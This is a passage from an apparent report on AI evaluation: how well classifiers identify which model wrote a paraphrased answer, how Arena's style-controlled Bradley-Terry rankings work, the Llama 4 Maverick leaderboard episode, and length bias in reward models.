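| Translations into Chinese | 92% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models differ in content as well as style. For example, ChatGPT tended to give more detail and Claude to be more concise. That is plausible, but the paraphrase test doesn't separate content from style. GPT-4o mini was instructed only to paraphrase while keeping the meaning, so it may have left headings, lists and length much as they were. The one-paragraph summaries removed most of those clues, and accuracy dropped sharply.

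Neutral rewriting standardises the format and evens out the length where it can, so it would probably hide the source better than an ordinary paraphrase but less well than a summary. Summaries hide the source better partly because they drop content. Developers would face the same trade-off as in the worked example, where losing evidence did more harm than leaving in some polish.

Standardising the format alone does not hide which model wrote an answer. Sun and colleagues asked four smaller models to answer in plain text without lists or bold type, and the classifier still identified the source of 91% of the answers, compared with 96% without the instruction. When answers were limited to 100 words in one paragraph, it identified 93%.

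These figures and an older finding can both be true, though they seem to conflict. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) reports that paraphrasing by a language model changes style far more than content and moves the text towards the paraphraser's own style, so software often attributes it to the paraphraser. A classifier trained only on untouched answers will pick up the rewriter's style. Sun and colleagues' classifiers were trained on thousands of rewritten answers labelled with their source, so they could learn what was left of each original. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites further studies in which the source model remained detectable after paraphrase or translation.

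Human raters are closer to the first situation, because they don't get thousands of labelled examples and a rewriter is likely to remove the phrases they might know a model by, such as ChatGPT's "certainly". The software did much worse with little training. With 10 examples, it identified the source among the four smaller models 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Raters would therefore probably find it difficult to name the source of a neutral rewrite, but no published study seems to have tested this. The nearest test, in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), used human authors. In it, 24 students chose which of two rewrites sounded more like the author of a post they had in front of them, which is easier than recalling a style from memory.

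LLM judges might recognise their own work more easily, since they have in effect seen a great deal of it. *Beyond the Surface* did not ask its judges to identify the source, so the bias that survived restyling may come from recognition or from shared taste. When that team trained two different models on the same set of conversations, both favoured themselves less. Sun and colleagues trained another pair in much the same way, and their classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing would give 50%). Recognition and shared taste are hard to separate here, because models that write alike are harder to tell apart and also have less reason to prefer their own answers.

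On a site that ranks models from different companies, a rater who recognises one of them can vote for the brand. When both answers come from a single model, as they often do in training, there is no source to hide, and rewriting can only help by removing differences in style between the answers. Sun and colleagues' classifier could hardly tell apart answers that one model had produced under different sampling settings, reaching at most 59.6% accuracy between two settings.

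## Style adjustment in public leaderboards and preference data

Public sites that rank AI models already mask the source of each answer. The best known began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to its *FAQ*. Visitors can also choose models by name to compare, but those votes don't count towards the rankings.

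Some visitors try to identify the models by asking them who they are. Arena uses a language model to find these conversations and discards their votes, which made up less than 4% of the total when its *Leaderboard Changelog* described the filter in July 2025. The filter can't catch voters who recognise a model by its style without asking. Arena also leaves each answer's length, layout and tone unchanged, so style can still influence voters who don't know which model wrote the answer.

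### The ranking formula

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. Each AI model gets a single number, its strength β, and

log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B)

Reward models use this formula, fitted to votes in the same way, but here the score is for the AI model as a whole rather than for one of its answers.

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that started the site, added terms for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the formula, which in plain notation is

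log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headings + γ₃ × lists + γ₄ × bold

Each style feature is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by their sum. For length, a 20-token gap gives −0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, and −0.33 when they have 20 and 40. The program estimates the γ coefficients together with the model strengths, and uses the same coefficients for every model and voter.

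Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times, and length is the only style feature. In half of the contests, both answers have 400 tokens. In the other half, A writes 200 tokens and B writes 600, a length difference of 0.5 in B's favour.

| Contests | Length difference | B wins | Log-odds that B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with equal lengths | 0 | 45% | −0.20 |
| 500 with B three times as long | 0.5 | 60% | +0.41 |
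| All 1,000 | | 52.5% | +0.10 |

The ordinary formula uses only the last row and puts B 0.10 ahead of A. With style control, the equal-length contests put B's strength 0.20 below A's, so A ranks above B. B's log-odds are 0.61 higher in the other contests than in the equal-length ones, and the formula attributes this difference to length, so γ = 0.61 / 0.5, or about 1.2.

On the real leaderboard, the program does this for many models at once. Each model's strength term can already account for its usual answer length, so the program estimates γ from answers that are longer or shorter than usual for the model that wrote them.

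### How far the rankings moved

Length mattered most. After normalizing the features to make them comparable, LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If it normalized them by dividing by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win 56% of the votes.

LMSYS listed the ranks of 20 models before and after the adjustment. The table shows the five that were tied for sixth place before it, and Claude 3 Opus.

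| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Half of the 20 models moved by two places or fewer, and ChatGPT-4o stayed first. Five models moved by at least five places. On difficult prompts the models moved somewhat less on average, although GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh. Many models had nearly equal scores, so a move of several places can reflect a small change in score.

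GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini are smaller versions of models that moved much less in the ranking. Grok-2 fell only from second to fifth. A small model may copy the layout and length of a larger model's answers more easily than its knowledge, although two cases are too few to establish that.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a second masked leaderboard with style control, built into a chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. After the style adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

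Arena originally showed the style-controlled rank in a separate column beside the main one. In an early 2025 copy of the leaderboard hosted by Hugging Face, a preview of Grok 3 ranks first in the main column and third with style control. The adjusted version seems to have become the default by August 2025. That month, Arena made the formula without style control the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there, which implies that the other leaderboards used style control. Style control is probably still the default for ordinary chat. Arena publishes the text, vision, search and document rankings in both versions.

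### What the style terms measure

These coefficients are good evidence that votes correlate with style, especially length, but they can't show that length causes the votes. LMSYS says that its analysis is observational and that explaining reasoning step by step, for example, may make an answer both longer and better. In the invented example, B might write 600 tokens only when it knows the subject well. The 60% would then partly reflect better answers, and style control would penalize B for them.

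LMSYS's figures show that the coefficient for one style feature can partly reflect another. With only formatting in the formula, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists was an association with longer answers. The coefficient for length barely changed when formatting was added (0.267 to 0.249). But nobody has added a measure of correctness or care, and doing so might shrink the length coefficient in the same way.

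Scale AI's leaderboard also controls for loading time, because users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to arrive. Scale AI suggests that people may subconsciously take a long wait as a sign of more thought. Sometimes they would be right, since the slow models included versions of Claude that reason at length before answering, and these did better than the ordinary versions on harder prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh and the ordinary version from second to fourth. Some of that drop may correct for a bias toward slow answers, and some may penalize reasoning that improved the answers.

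More votes would not solve this problem. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time, so they are unlikely to be noise. But the length coefficient would also be stable if longer answers were consistently better.

Style control also can't show what voters would choose if they read plain text. It predicts which answer would win if both had the same length and the same number of headings, lists and bold phrases, but all the votes it uses came from people reading the original answers. The prediction assumes that length affects votes equally whether the voter wants a recipe or a proof. Arena's decision about its search leaderboard suggests that this assumption fails, at least between kinds of task. Experiments that change the text don't need this assumption.

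The formula adjusts for only four features, and none of them captures a confident tone. It would make no adjustment between a confident wrong answer and a hesitant correct one of the same length and layout. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and sentiment after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. Sentiment comes closer to capturing tone than the original features do, but a cheerful answer isn't necessarily a confident one, and Arena warns that positive sentiment may itself be associated with better answers.

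### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025 visitors to the LMArena leaderboard began asking about Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick. The leaderboard listed "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was not the version Meta had released to the public. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and promised to add the released version.

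The experimental Maverick remained popular with voters. It ranks ninth when LMArena's *Arena-Rank* applies the ordinary formula, without style control, to votes released in July 2025. That puts it just below OpenAI's o3 and other leading models and just above Gemini 2.5 Flash. The released version, in the same data, is outside the top ten. On Scale AI's leaderboard, which lists only publicly available models, the released Maverick came last of 13 without style control and twelfth with it. Without style control, Gemini 2.5 Flash was fifth there and o3 ninth. The comparison is rough because Scale AI's users and prompts differ from Arena's, but it suggests a large gap between the two Mavericks.

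Voters could not see Meta's name when they chose the experimental version, so brand loyalty can't explain its success. The two versions share a developer and a model line and apparently differ mainly in tuning for human preference, so comparing them is close to an experiment. But LMArena did not say in its statement what the tuning changed. It could have made answers longer, warmer or more helpful, and the original style control would fully measure only the change in length.

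LMArena responded by changing its rules. It says it now ranks only generally available models, and since September 2025 it has marked the scores of models tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules make it more likely that the ranked model is the one people can use, but they do not stop developers from tuning the released model to please voters. Developers can also enter unreleased models under codenames and use the votes to decide which to release, which favours whatever sways voters even if nobody trains on the votes.

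### Preference models and the growing gap

The same adjustment can be applied to a model that predicts votes. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on as many as 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on one another's replies. They then tested how well the models' scores predicted other people's judgements of AI answers.

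On questions with a correct answer, and on answers with planted errors, the largest model improved as it saw more data. On test sets of subjective preferences it did not. Wang and colleagues suspected that style was part of the reason and scored each model in two ways:

- without style control, the predicted log-odds are α × (difference in reward)
- with style control, they are α × (difference in reward) + β × (differences in length, headings, lists and bold text)

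Because α and β were fitted to the judgements in the test set, the additional terms can't make the fit worse, and only the size of the improvement is informative. The improvement was substantial for Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4 judgements, and it grew with the size of the reward model and the amount of training data. The fit to expert judgements from the HelpSteer2 dataset hardly changed.

Arena uses style terms to remove the credit for style from a model's score, whereas Wang and colleagues use them to supply a preference for style that the larger reward models had partly lost, so that a reward model isn't marked down for lacking it. With this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted subjective preferences better than the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's judgements, where it was still slightly worse. More training data still brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues don't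 explain why.

On held-out Stack Exchange pairs, people tended to prefer longer answers, but the reward models' choices followed length more closely than people's did. This gap narrowed during training. Early on, a model already picked the answer people preferred 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second slowly rose. A reward model trained on few comparisons may therefore exaggerate its raters' preferences, so surface cues are a particular concern in small preference datasets.

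The largest reward model gained the most from adding a length term. If voters preferred longer answers only because they were better, a model that measured quality perfectly would gain nothing from that term. Either Arena's voters reward length for its own sake, or longer answers have some merit that a model trained on Stack Exchange fails to capture, perhaps because Stack Exchange users want shorter answers than people who chat with an AI.

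The expert judgements make the first explanation somewhat more likely. HelpSteer2's annotators followed specific guidelines, and several people judged each answer, whereas Arena's voters can use any standard they like. Wang and colleagues suggest that these checks explain why controlling for style made so little difference. But the two datasets contain different questions and answers, so the experts may have seen pairs that differed less in style.

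Instructions may matter for LLM judges too. Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt in two public tests, Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval, and the average length of the chosen answers fell as training went on. In Arena Hard, the LLM judge is told to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, and scores showed much the same trends with and without style control. In Alpaca Eval, the judge is asked only which answer people would prefer, and scores rose and fell with length until the researchers adjusted for it. The Arena Hard judge also reasons in writing before it decides, so the difference can't be attributed to the instructions alone.
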